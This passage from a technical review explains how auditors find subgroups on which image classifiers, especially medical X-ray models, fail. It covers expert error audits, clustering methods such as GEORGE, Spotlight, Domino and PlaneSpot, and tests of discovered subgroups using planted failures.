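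Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap when they trained a simple classifier on the features of MedCLIP, one of the six models. Its AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. They may have made a different comparison, however, because their data also divide the films without a collapsed lung by whether they show a drain. If they compared films with drains only to other films with drains, the drain could not help the classifier, and the small gap would be weak evidence that it ignores drains. Another model produced the drain labels for the films without a collapsed lung, and it had missed a drain in three of the five films that the team inspected.

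Once an expert has named a subgroup, other people can often label it. Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, had two data scientists without medical training mark drains on 3,709 films after studying guides and medical literature. A drain detector trained on their labels had an AUC of 0.92 on films they had labelled and 0.90 on a separate set labelled by a radiologist. The researchers still advise against using such labels for final tests of a model. The labelling depended on a radiologist first recognising that drains mattered.

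### A first attempt at clustering

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the subgroups automatically. For each class, they ran k-means, an algorithm that divides items into *k* clusters around central points, on the features that the model computes just before its final answer. They tried *k* from 2 to 5, and for each *k* they picked the two clusters of more than 100 items whose error rates differed most. Of these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were furthest apart.

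The table shows how common each subgroup was in the cluster where the model made more errors, in the cluster where it made fewer, and in the whole class.

| Class | Subgroup | High-error cluster | Low-error cluster | Whole class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| Carnivores | Bears | 36% | 6% | 20% |
| Outdoor scenes | Forests | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| Household objects | Lamps | 28% | 12% | 20% |
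| Abnormal limb X-rays | Implanted metal | 29% | 26% | 11% |
| Abnormal limb X-rays | Worn joints | 12% | 8% | 43% |

The clusters separated drains well. A radiologist comparing 20 films from each cluster would see about three drains in one set and 17 in the other. For lamps, the same comparison would give about six and two, a difference that is easy to overlook among other household objects. On MURA, the method found almost nothing, although the model did worst on the worn-joint subgroup.

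The researchers judged the clusters against subgroups they already knew. The experts had found the drains and worn joints, and the CIFAR-100 subgroups came with the dataset. The experiment therefore shows that clustering can sometimes recover a known subgroup, but not whether a person given only the clusters would have discovered the drains. The study also reports clusters for only three of the 20 broad photograph classes, too few to show how often the method works.

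### A formal procedure for hospitals

Error auditing depends on one expert's judgment, so Liu and colleagues built a more systematic procedure around it, called the medical algorithmic audit. Auditors first define the software's purpose and intended benefit. They then map how it fits into patient care, list the ways it could fail, and collect the data, model details and earlier test results. After testing, they decide whether staff can keep using the software, and under what limits.

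The list of possible failures helps auditors choose which subgroups to label. They rate each failure by how serious it would be, how often it is likely to occur and how easily staff would catch it, then combine the ratings to rank the failures. In an audit of the Adelaide hip-fracture model, severity ran from 1 (no injury) to 4 (possible injury or death), and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). The auditors left out the detection rating because staff could not easily detect most of the failures. Liu and colleagues warn that the ranking only orders risks and cannot show that a system is safe.

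In the testing stage, auditors check groups defined by recorded fields such as age and sex, then groups that a specialist has listed for the task, which often need new labels. They also read the errors to look for patterns that nobody listed. Liu and colleagues treat any gap found this way as tentative until it is checked in a larger sample, because small groups and many comparisons produce false alarms.

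*Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2021) reports the hip audit in full. The audit used 400 X-rays, half of them with fractures. Results by sex, age and type of fracture showed nothing unusual. The model did slightly worse on patients over 80, but so did the radiologists. The earlier weakness on subtle fractures did not stand out either, though the sample had only nine such fractures.

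The auditor then examined the model's ten mistakes. Three involved hips with Paget's disease, which distorts the structure of bone, or a badly deformed joint. A search of all 400 X-rays found only six such hips, so the error rate was 50% in this group, compared with 2.5% overall. The true rate in the group could be well below 50%, because the Wilson interval for three errors in six cases runs from 19% to 81% and the auditor chose the group after seeing the mistakes. Even so, the audit found a group that a specialist's detailed list of fracture types did not include, because the list described the fractures and not the bones around them.

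One possible response was to stop using the model on patients with deformed hips if more data confirmed the problem. That works only if staff can recognise these patients before the model reads the X-ray.

All 400 X-rays came from one hospital, so neither the list nor the error review could show how the model would do elsewhere. On 81 X-rays from Stanford, its AUC was still 0.98, but at the same threshold its sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75%. The model ranked most fractures above normal hips, but it scored a quarter of the fractures below the threshold that had worked in Adelaide.

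### Recent hospital audits

Larger expert reviews take a lot of labour. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, a British study from 2024, used 30 radiologists with an average of 13 years' experience to check software that detects bleeding in the brain. They read each scan before looking at the original report and the software's output, which reduced the risk that either would influence their reading. Only one auditor saw each patient's images, so no second reader could catch mistakes.

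Error review can also show how much a mistake matters. In a 2025 study of chest X-ray software, *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays*, radiologists reviewed the findings the software had missed. Many were small, doubtful or visible only from the side. Of 38 films with a missed opacity (a patch that looks too white), the software had still marked 25 as abnormal, so a doctor would probably have looked at them anyway.

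Even in very large studies, subgroups listed in advance can contain few cases. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, published in 2026, compared screening with and without AI among 45,602 women and found no notable differences between subgroups. But 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers. On Siemens machines, the AI arm's sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower, a difference of two cancers out of 35. The 95% interval runs from 14.3 points lower to no difference, so the result neither confirms nor rules out a problem with those machines.

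A 2026 guide for hospitals, *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, suggests a longer list that includes insurance status, body build, other illnesses and access to scanners. A longer list will catch more failures, but only those linked to a property that someone thought to record. Bissoto and colleagues searched clinical images automatically and found some subgroups that they could not match to any recorded fact about the patient, the disease or how the image was taken.

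## Finding hidden subgroups by clustering

Software can cluster items with similar embeddings to look for subgroups on which a model often fails and that no expert thought to list. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues formed clusters with k-means and only then compared their error rates. Several later methods use the model's errors to form the clusters.

### The task

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, define the task for a trained classifier and a set of labelled items. A subgroup *S* is a set of items that share a property an expert in the field would recognise. The classifier underperforms on *S* if

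accuracy inside *S* < accuracy outside *S* − ε

where ε is the smallest gap that matters for the application. They used 10 percentage points in their tests. The hospital's classifier is right on 50% of the bedside films and 95% of the others, so the bedside films qualify easily.

The method receives the items, their labels and the classifier, but no list of properties. It returns several sets of items. It succeeds if, for every failing subgroup *S*, at least one returned set satisfies

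share of the returned set that belongs to *S* > β

for a threshold β. A set of three bedside films would pass this test, although it says little about the other 97. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, therefore also require the returned sets to cover enough of the subgroup. If a model fails on all zebras and the method returns only zebras with people, the auditor will draw too narrow a conclusion.

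*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) studies whether people can describe such sets correctly. It compares a subgroup with the whole dataset instead of the remaining items, which makes the gap for the bedside films 40.5 points instead of 45.

The hard part is ensuring that the examples in a set share a property. Without this requirement, a method could return the classifier's 95 mistakes as one set with an accuracy of zero. Software can't directly test whether a person would find a set meaningful, so most methods look for examples with similar embeddings instead.

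### The usual steps

The auditor first computes an embedding for each item, often hundreds of numbers long, and usually reduces it to fewer numbers to make clustering easier. An algorithm then groups the items, and the software ranks the clusters so that a reviewer sees the worst ones first. A person or another model describes what the items in each cluster have in common. The items should come from data that the model did not train on.

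Ten imaginary films, all showing collapsed lungs, help to compare the methods. Each film's embedding is a single number.

| Embedding | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | missed | found | found | found | found | found | found | missed | missed | missed |

The films form two groups of five based on position alone. The classifier misses one film in the left group and three in the right group.

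### GEORGE: clusters within each class

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduces GEORGE, a method designed to train classifiers that do well on every subgroup. To look for subgroups, its first stage clusters each class separately, using features from the classifier's second-to-last layer.

Before clustering, GEORGE usually reduces the features with UMAP, an algorithm that draws a map on which close neighbours stay close. For some datasets it keeps a single number instead:

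loss component = (*w* · *v*) / |*w*|

Here *v* is the item's feature vector and *w* is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes. The number measures how far the item lies towards one class or the other. Clustering on this number mostly picks out items that the classifier got wrong or nearly got wrong. Sohoni and colleagues call this method crude, but it can work when a rare subgroup has a much higher error rate than the rest.

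GEORGE then fits a Gaussian mixture, a set of bell-shaped clouds, to each class. It tries 2 to 10 clouds and keeps the number with the best average silhouette score. For one item, the score is

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is the average distance to the other items in its cluster and *b* is the average distance to the items in the nearest other cluster. If the ten films form two clusters of five, the film at 8 has *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 6, which gives 0.75. The average for all ten is 0.64.

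Ordinary clustering often merged small groups into large ones. So when GEORGE uses UMAP, it also splits each cluster into five pieces and keeps any piece that has a better silhouette score and enough items.

In one test, Sohoni and colleagues applied GEORGE to a skin-lesion classifier with an overall AUC of 0.957. GEORGE separated benign lesions photographed with a brightly coloured patch from those without one. In 70% of runs, it also found a cluster in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy for diagnosis. The classifier's AUC was 0.922 on the images without a patch and 0.875 on the biopsied lesions. The patches appeared in 48% of the benign images and made them easy to classify, which raised the overall AUC.

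GEORGE never puts items from different classes in one cluster. So if the bedside machine caused errors on both normal films and films of collapsed lungs, GEORGE would at best report two separate problems.

### Spotlight: a region of high loss

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search for one region at a time and allow it to cross class boundaries. Each item *i*, with embedding *x*<sub>i</sub>, gets a weight that falls with its distance from a centre μ:

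*k*<sub>i</sub> = max(1 − τ(*x*<sub>i</sub> − μ)², 0)

A larger τ makes the region narrower. The algorithm adjusts μ and τ to make the weighted average of the losses ℓ<sub>i</sub> as high as possible:

Σ *k*<sub>i</sub>ℓ<sub>i</sub> / Σ *k*<sub>i</sub>, subject to Σ *k*<sub>i</sub> ≥ *S*

In this formula, *S* is the minimum total weight. Without it, the region could shrink to the single item with the highest loss.

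Suppose each missed film in the example has a loss of 2 and each of the others has a loss of 0.2, so the average is 0.92. With *S* = 2.5, a spotlight centred on 9 with τ = 0.25 gives weights of 0.75, 1 and 0.75 to the films at 8, 9 and 10, and zero to the others. The weighted average loss is 2, the highest possible. With *S* = 5, the spotlight would have to include some films that the classifier got right, because it missed only four.

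The spotlight starts out covering the whole dataset and gradually narrows. The method then reduces the losses of the items it has found and searches again for another region.

d'Eon and colleagues applied Spotlight to a model that judges whether Amazon reviews are positive. The first region contained reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative because it had trained only on English sentences. The individual reviews with the highest loss were nearly all mislabelled, such as a complaint about a CD with a rating of four or five stars. Ranking single items by loss therefore found wrong labels, while searching for a region of high loss found a subgroup.

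### Domino: labels and predictions in the clusters

The loss alone does not separate false positives from false negatives. Eyuboglu and colleagues' method, Domino, uses the labels and predictions directly. It fits a mixture of clusters by maximising

Σ<sub>i</sub> log Σ<sub>j</sub> P(*j*) × P(*z*<sub>i</sub> | *j*) × [P(*y*<sub>i</sub> | *j*) × P(*ŷ*<sub>i</sub> | *j*)]<sup>γ</sup>

For item *i* and cluster *j*, P(*j*) is the cluster's share of the data, and P(*z*<sub>i</sub> | *j*) measures how well the item's embedding fits the cluster's bell-shaped distribution. The other two terms are the share of the cluster with the item's label *y*<sub>i</sub> and the share with the item's prediction *ŷ*<sub>i</sub>. If γ is 0, only the embeddings matter. A higher γ favours clusters whose items have the same kind of error.

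Domino uses embeddings from a model that learned to match images with text, such as CLIP. It reduces long embeddings to 128 numbers and fits 25 clusters. Each cluster starts with items that mostly have the same label and the same prediction, for example collapsed lungs classified as normal. Domino then ranks the clusters by the difference between predictions and labels:

score = Σ<sub>c</sub> |share predicted as *c* − share labelled *c*|

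In the right group of five films, all the labels are "collapsed lung" but only 40% of the predictions are. The score is |0.4 − 1| + |0.6 − 0| = 1.2, compared with 0.4 for the left group. A weakness of this ranking is that a cluster with equal numbers of false positives and false negatives would score zero, because its label and prediction shares would match. Domino's clusters tend to contain one kind of error, which makes this less likely.

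To describe a cluster, Domino subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class from the average embedding of the cluster. It then picks the phrase whose text embedding best matches the difference. The phrases come from a prepared list and can be nonsense. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) quotes "a photo of setup by banana" as an example of the descriptions that methods of this kind produce.

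### How the weight on errors changes the clusters

A simplified version of Domino shows the effect of γ on the ten films. It has two clusters of equal weight, each with a standard deviation of 1, and puts each film in exactly one of them. The label term drops out because all ten labels are the same. Apart from a constant, maximising the likelihood then means minimising

cost = ½ × Σ (distance from cluster mean)² + γ × Σ −ln(share of cluster with same prediction)

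If the films are split by position, the squared distances add to 10 in each group, so the first term is 10. In the left group, where the classifier missed one of the five films, the error term is −ln 0.2 − 4 ln 0.8 = 2.50. In the right group, it is −3 ln 0.6 − 2 ln 0.4 = 3.37. The total is 10 + 5.87γ.

| Clusters | Position term | Error term | Cost if γ = 1 | Cost if γ = 5 | Cost if γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
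| 0–4 and 6–10 | 10.0 | 5.87γ | 15.9 | 39.3 | 68.7 |
| 0–7 and 8–10 | 20.7 | 2.87γ | 23.6 | 35.1 | 49.4 |
| 1–7 and 0, 8–10 | 44.8 | 0 | 44.8 | 44.8 | 44.8 |

With γ = 1, the optimal clustering splits the films by position. With γ = 5, it puts the three missed films on the right in their own cluster. With γ = 10, that cluster also includes the missed film at 0, far from the other three. The classifier may have missed that film for an unrelated reason, so a reviewer could look for something the four have in common and find nothing. The values of γ at which the clusters change depend on the scale of the embedding.

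A cluster that contains only errors may be just part of a subgroup. If only the films from 8 to 10 come from the bedside machine, γ = 5 finds the right group. If all five films from 6 to 10 do, γ = 1 finds the right group, and γ = 5 would suggest that the classifier misses every bedside film when it misses three out of five. Plumb and colleagues warn that methods that search for errors can mislead auditors in this way. The auditor therefore has to measure accuracy again on other items from the subgroup.

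### PlaneSpot: a map plus confidence

Plumb and colleagues' own method, PlaneSpot, handles one class at a time and reduces the classifier's features to a two-dimensional map. To draw the map, it uses scvis, an algorithm that biologists use to identify types of cell. It then adds the classifier's confidence in the correct class as a third coordinate:

position = (map *x*, map *y*, *w* × confidence)

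The map coordinates run from 0 to 1, and *w* sets how much confidence counts. PlaneSpot fits a Gaussian mixture to these points and chooses the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit but penalises extra clusters. It ranks the clusters by

score = error rate × number of errors

If the same formula ranked clusters from the whole hospital dataset, a cluster of exactly the 100 bedside films would score 0.5 × 50 = 25. The other 900 films would score 0.05 × 45 = 2.25, and a cluster of four films, all misclassified, would score 1 × 4 = 4. The formula therefore ranks a large group with a high error rate above a few isolated mistakes.

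| Method | Usual embedding | Reduced to | Where errors come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | Classifier's features | Up to 2 numbers | In the loss component, if used, and when comparing clusters |
| Spotlight | Classifier's features | Not reduced | The search looks for high loss |
| Domino | Image-and-text model | 128 numbers | Labels and predictions help form the clusters |
| PlaneSpot | Classifier's features | 2 numbers | Confidence is a third coordinate |

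### Which embedding to use

The classifier's own features represent what it uses to make decisions and may leave out much else. Features from an outside model capture more general properties, but they may represent X-rays poorly if that model was trained on everyday photographs.

Eyuboglu and colleagues applied the same clustering method to embeddings from outside models and to the classifier's own features. They counted how many of the ten most typical items in a cluster belonged to the known failing subgroup. For classifiers trained on photographs, the outside embeddings raised this share by nearly 15 points. The advantage was much smaller when the failure came from a spurious correlate. A classifier that relies on a correlate such as chest drains has to represent it in its features, but it may never have learned to distinguish a rare kind of item.

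Sohoni and colleagues found that whether it was better to cluster the classifier's own features or another model's embeddings depended on the dataset. One of their classifiers sorted faces into blond and not blond, and did badly on blond men, who made up 6% of the blond faces. When they clustered the classifier's features, one cluster contained 88% of the blond men, but only 14% of the faces in that cluster were blond men. When they clustered embeddings from BiT, a model trained on a very large image collection, the best cluster contained 68% of the blond men, and 93% of its faces were blond men.

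On the other three datasets, the classifier's own features worked better. Sohoni and colleagues had removed most of the 8s from a set of handwritten digits, and the remaining 8s never formed their own cluster in BiT's embeddings.

Choosing by silhouette score would have led to the wrong embedding for the faces, because BiT's score was lower there too. An auditor should therefore try both kinds of embedding. This takes little extra computing, since BiT embeddings and clusters for more than 160,000 faces took 46 minutes.

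The number of dimensions the embedding is reduced to, and the method used to reduce it, also affect the result. Plumb and colleagues tested PlaneSpot on artificial images of coloured shapes, where they had created failing subgroups by mislabelling certain kinds of training image. PlaneSpot recovered 85% of the subgroups from a two-dimensional map and 53% from a 16-dimensional one. It recovered 70% from a two-dimensional map made with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation.

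### Subgroups that the embedding does not separate

A clustering method can use only the differences in the numbers it receives. Suppose 10% of the films of collapsed lungs come from the bedside machine, and their embeddings have the same distribution as those of the other films. For any region *R* of the embedding space,

P(bedside | *R*) = 0.1 × P(*R* | bedside) / P(*R*) = 0.1

because P(*R* | bedside) equals P(*R*). Apart from chance variation, every cluster based on the embeddings is then 10% bedside films, whatever algorithm the auditor uses.

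Adding the errors helps only up to a point. If the classifier misses 50% of the bedside films and 5% of the others, the bedside share of the missed films is

0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.53

A method can reach this share by returning all the missed films as one cluster. But a radiologist doing an error audit would start with the same list, so the clustering would add nothing.

The classifier's own features always carry some information about a failing subgroup. Sohoni and colleagues point out that if two subgroups of the same class had identical feature distributions, the classifier would do equally well on both, because its answer depends only on the features. A gap of 45 points therefore means that the feature distributions differ. But they may differ only in that more of the bedside films lie on the wrong side of the decision boundary, in which case clustering still gives only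 the list of errors.

The type of network also matters. On the handwritten digits, a convolutional network, designed for images, separated the digits well in its features, while a simpler network trained on the same labels separated them much less clearly.

A method may merge two subgroups even when the embedding separates them. Plumb and colleagues looked at ten tests in which PlaneSpot had mostly failed in this way. In eight of them, a person could easily see the subgroups as separate areas on the map, so the map is worth checking as well as the list of clusters.

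### The number and size of clusters

Clustering merges a small failing subgroup into a larger one if there are too few clusters, and splits a real subgroup if there are too many. Sohoni and colleagues trained a classifier to sort digits into "below five" and "five or above", so each class contained five digits. They then retrained it to do well on the cluster where it performed worst, and measured its accuracy on the digit where it performed worst.

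| Clusters per class | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on worst digit | 95.0% | 96.3% | 95.9% | 94.4% | 90.8% |

Five clusters, the true number of digits in each class, worked best. An auditor looking for unknown subgroups does not know this number. Ten clusters did only slightly worse here, but 100 did worse than two.

Small clusters also produce false alarms. If 1,000 films fall into 100 clusters of ten and the errors are spread at random at a rate of 9.5%, each cluster has about a 6% chance of containing three or more errors. About six clusters would have error rates of at least 30% by chance.

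A minimum size reduces such alarms but hides rare subgroups. d'Eon and colleagues tried spotlight sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data. The smallest spotlights contained too few items to show a pattern, and the largest mixed different kinds of items. They settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data. In the hospital's dataset, 2% is 20 films, so a spotlight of that size could not isolate a group of five.

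Plumb and colleagues varied the main setting of each method on 20 of their artificial datasets.

| Setting | Values tried | Planted subgroups recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Domino: weight on errors, γ | 5, 10, 15, 20 | 48%, 72%, 70%, 60% |
| Spotlight: minimum size | 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% | 49%, 88%, 88%, 48% |
| PlaneSpot: weight on confidence, *w* | 0, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 | 57%, 95%, 88%, 87% |

Domino's results rise and then fall as γ grows, as in the ten-film example. Spotlight had the same average with minimum sizes of 1% and 2%, but the two settings differed in how well it found narrowly and broadly defined subgroups. A single setting may therefore miss some of a model's subgroups. Plumb and colleagues could tune the settings because they knew the true subgroups, but an auditor has to try several settings and compare the clusters.

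### Searching by named properties

The four methods above form clusters first and describe them later. HiBug2, a method by Chen and colleagues, reverses the order. A model that takes both images and text as input generates properties that might cause errors, such as lighting, background or whether something hides part of the object. It finds them by comparing pairs of images and looking for features that could make two classes appear similar. It then lists possible values for each property and assigns one to every image.

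A subgroup is any combination of values, such as "dark" and "partly hidden", and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten properties with four values each give 40 subgroups defined by one property, 720 by two and 7,680 by three. HiBug2 keeps the search manageable by dropping any combination with fewer than ten images. If only eight images are dark, no more than eight can be both dark and partly hidden, so HiBug2 can skip every other combination that includes "dark". It can't use accuracy to skip combinations in this way, because adding a property can raise or lower accuracy. After the search, HiBug2 removes combinations on which the model does better than on the broader group they belong to.

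Every subgroup found this way comes with a description. But if the list of properties leaves out the type of X-ray machine, HiBug2 cannot name bedside films as a subgroup. An expert's list has the same limitation, although a model can propose and label many more properties than a radiologist has time for.

CB-SLICE, from Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, works with concept bottleneck models. These first predict named concepts, such as a bird's size or the background, and then choose a label from those predictions alone. For each misclassified item, CB-SLICE measures how much the answer would change if it set a concept to absent or present. If the model gives the concept a probability of *c*,

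influence = (1 − *c*) × change if absent + *c* × change if present

CB-SLICE keeps the most influential concepts and clusters the misclassified items by their predicted values for those concepts. The training objective also favours clusters whose items share the same true concepts and the same mistaken ones. To name a cluster, CB-SLICE finds the concepts that, if changed, would move items out of it.

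In one example, the model misclassified land birds as waterbirds because it had wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset were waterbirds. An engineer can learn more from this explanation than from a list of similar photographs.

In Konforti and colleagues' tests, CB-SLICE matched known subgroups more closely than Domino, GEORGE, HiBug2 and Spotlight in nearly every comparison. But the concept lists already included the properties that defined those subgroups, such as the background in bird images, which probably helped. CB-SLICE also needs a concept bottleneck model, so a hospital with an ordinary classifier would have to train a new model or build one on top of its existing classifier.

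### Adding metadata and reports

Many hospitals record useful properties for only some of their images. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, describe CAPRA, which predicts missing fields such as age group or image quality from the image. It uses a small set with complete metadata to correct the predicted probabilities:

corrected = (1 − λ) × predicted probability + λ × frequency in the small set

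The frequency is how often a value is correct when the predictor chooses it. If the predictor gives "bedside" a probability of 0.9 but only 70% of the films it calls bedside really are, λ = 0.5 averages the two to 0.8. CAPRA then compares the classifier's error rates along one property at a time, because many combinations of properties would contain too few patients. It also ignores groups that are too small.

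CAPRA's groups are easy for a doctor to understand, but they cover only properties that someone recorded in the small set. CAPRA fills gaps in known metadata, so it cannot discover an unexpected property.

In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) extend Domino to combinations of chest X-rays, written reports and metadata. They turn the metadata into short sentences, compute an embedding for each source, join the embeddings and cluster them with Domino's formula. To explain a cluster, they look for words that are more prominent in its reports and metadata than in those of correctly classified X-rays of the same class.

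They trained classifiers with three kinds of planted failure: a spurious correlation with medical devices, a shortage of side views, and wrong labels on some frontal views. The table gives the failing subgroup's share of the ten most typical films in the best cluster. The last row gives the subgroup's share of all misclassified films, without clustering.

| Information used | Spurious correlate | Rare view | Wrong labels |
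|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| Image and metadata | 64% | 76% | 69% |
| Report and metadata | 55% | 85% | 74% |
| Metadata | 54% | 91% | 36% |
| All misclassified films | 47% | 30% | 67% |

Metadata did best on the rare views because it recorded the view directly, and an auditor could have found that subgroup by sorting on that field. With wrong labels, several versions did no better than the full list of errors, and more than half of the metadata-only runs produced no usable cluster. Each test set had only 300 films, with 20% of them in the failing subgroup. Raising that share to 30% improved every version. The team used the known answer to choose the best cluster, so an auditor should expect lower figures.

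The words were often more useful than the clusters' precision suggests. In the tests with wrong labels, "portable" repeatedly stood out. Portable machines usually take frontal views, so the word pointed to the affected films, although it described the equipment rather than the view.

Most of these methods assume one prediction per item, which suits X-ray classification better than object detection. In a street scene, a model may find nine pedestrians and miss one. *GH-ESD* (2025) points out that even methods adapted to object detection still calculate errors for whole images. It proposes testing hypotheses about individual objects and their surroundings instead, which would let an auditor examine the missed pedestrian separately from the other nine.

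## Testing whether discovered subgroups are real

Subgroup methods look for items on which a model does badly, so the accuracy they report for a group is often too low. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. A method could return only the 10% that the model got wrong. A reviewer would correctly describe the group as "zebras with people", see an accuracy of zero, and conclude that the model gets all such images wrong.

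Selection bias arises when an auditor uses the same mistakes to choose a group and to measure its error rate. CB-SLICE, by Konforti and colleagues, clusters only misclassified items, so accuracy in each cluster is zero by design. Methods that also cluster correctly classified items have less of this bias, but they still favour groups with many errors.

In the hospital example, a method might return 40 bedside films, 36 of which the classifier got wrong. The group is real, but its accuracy appears to be 10%, although the classifier is right on 50% of all bedside films. The method might also return 20 misclassified films that all happen to show women. "Films of women" would describe them accurately, even if the classifier does just as well on women as on men.

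### Measuring again on new items

An auditor can test whether a group is real by writing down what its items have in common, collecting new items that match the description, and measuring accuracy on them. The description should be clear enough that someone who has never seen the group can tell whether a new item matches. In their instructions to participants, Johnson and colleagues reject "small tennis rackets" because people will disagree about what counts as small, and suggest "tennis rackets designed for children" instead.

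Even a clear description of a subgroup may need rules for deciding which items belong to it. For "people feeding a giraffe", the researchers required at least one person in the photograph, and food in the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth. People just standing next to a giraffe did not count. Whoever applies the rules should not see the model's answers, because they may be tempted to exclude a borderline item that the model got right.

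The number of new items determines how small a gap the test can confirm. Suppose the hospital collects 40 new bedside films and 400 others, and the classifier's error rates are again 50% and 5%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.50 × 0.50/40 + 0.05 × 0.95/400) = 0.080

The gap is 45 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 29 to 61. If the error rate on bedside films were 15%, the gap would be 10 points, with an interval from about −1 to 21. Forty films are therefore enough to confirm a very large gap but not a moderate one.

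An auditor can also test a group without describing it, by freezing the search method's rules and using them to assign new items to groups. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026), which covers models that predict patients' risks, recommends comparing each group's original performance gap with its gap in independent data. It also suggests repeating the analysis without the smallest groups, whose gaps are the least stable. These checks show whether a gap is reproducible, but someone still has to work out what the group's items have in common before a hospital can act on it.

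A gap that persists on new items may still have a different cause from the one in the description. Patients who need a bedside X-ray are usually sicker than others, and their illness might cause more of the classifier's errors than the X-ray machine does. A stronger test changes only the suspected property. In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, Mansouri (2026) ran such a test on classifiers that distinguish water birds from land birds. Mansouri chose water birds photographed on water as the group before testing, then cut out each bird and placed it on a new background.

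The classifiers were 93.2% accurate when the birds were pasted onto new water backgrounds and 40.6% accurate when the same birds were pasted onto land backgrounds. The water backgrounds served as a control, showing that cutting and pasting did not itself reduce accuracy much. The classifiers had been right on 92.0% of the original photographs in this group, so a search for groups with many errors would probably have missed it. Hospitals can rarely run such a test, because they would have to X-ray the same patient on two machines.

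### Models with planted failures

Re-measuring a group shows whether it is real but not how many failing subgroups the search missed. To measure this, Plumb and colleagues trained models to fail on subgroups they had chosen. They generated images of coloured shapes and trained classifiers to detect squares. Six to eight properties, such as colour or texture, varied from image to image, and each chosen subgroup was a combination of five to seven values, for example a striped square with text on a speckled background. The researchers gave every training image in these subgroups the wrong label.

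The trained models were right on almost none of the images in the planted subgroups and about 99% of the rest. The researchers therefore had a complete list of the subgroups on which the models failed, which nobody has for a model trained on real photographs.

They say that a returned set belongs to a planted subgroup if at least 80% of its images come from that subgroup. The subgroup counts as found if the sets that belong to it together contain at least 80% of its images. This gives two measures:

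discovery rate = subgroups found / subgroups planted

false discovery rate = sets that belong to no planted subgroup / sets returned

Suppose the 100 bedside films are the only subgroup on which the hospital's classifier fails, and a method returns three sets that do not overlap:

| Returned set | Films | Bedside films | Share from the bedside machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 42 | 84% |
| B | 45 | 40 | 89% |
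| C | 30 | 12 | 40% |

Sets A and B belong to the subgroup and together contain 82 of its 100 films, so the discovery rate is 100%. Set C doesn't belong to any failing subgroup, so the false discovery rate is one in three. If the classifier also failed on children's films and the method missed them, the discovery rate would be 50%.

Plumb and colleagues tested four methods on 100 models trained on images of shapes and 65 models trained on photographs from COCO. The photograph models detected animals, vehicles or furniture, and their planted failures were on subgroups such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". One of the four methods, Barlow, splits the images with a decision tree.

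| Method | Discovery rate, shapes | False discovery rate, shapes | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

All four methods did much worse on photographs, even though Plumb and colleagues lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50%. The best method, PlaneSpot, which they developed, missed about half of the planted subgroups. The researchers could not calculate a false discovery rate for photographs because a returned set that matches no planted subgroup may show a real failure that nobody planted.

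The low false discovery rates on shapes make the methods look somewhat better than they are. The rates exclude every model for which a method found nothing, and they cover only as many of the top-ranked sets as the method needed to reach its discovery rate. An auditor who reads the whole list will probably find more false alarms.

Domino overtook Spotlight on photographs partly because it uses CLIP embeddings, which suit everyday photographs better than drawings of shapes. When the researchers gave Domino the classifier's own features instead, its discovery rate on shapes rose from 0.64 to 0.80.

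### Rare and multiple subgroups

Every method found a smaller share of the planted subgroups when a model had two or three instead of one. The false discovery rate also rose in the tests on shapes. Many benchmarks plant only one failure per model, so they probably overstate how well the methods work on real models, which may have several.

Narrowly defined subgroups were also harder to find. In the shape images, each additional property roughly halves the number of matching images, so a subgroup with seven properties is much rarer than one with five. All the methods except Spotlight found fewer of the rarer subgroups. On photographs, all four methods did worse on combinations such as "elephants with people" than on single objects such as "zebras".

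When discovery methods missed a subgroup of shapes, it was often because they had merged it with other subgroups. Depending on the method, 33% to 57% of the images in missed subgroups ended up in a set that mixed several failing subgroups. A reviewer who finds two different patterns in one set should therefore test each separately.

The planted failures may differ from natural ones. Few real subgroups have a wrong label on every training item, but weaker faults often did not produce the intended failures. When Plumb and colleagues mislabelled each image with 50% probability, only 36 of 50 models learned all their planted failures. At 30%, only five did. When they left the subgroups out of the training data, none of the 50 models did.

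Even with every label wrong, 25 of the 90 photograph models failed to learn all their planted failures, and the researchers excluded those models. Models were less likely to learn failures planted in narrow subgroups, so the remaining tests contain a larger share of broad subgroups, which are easier to find. The discovery rates on photographs may therefore still be too high.

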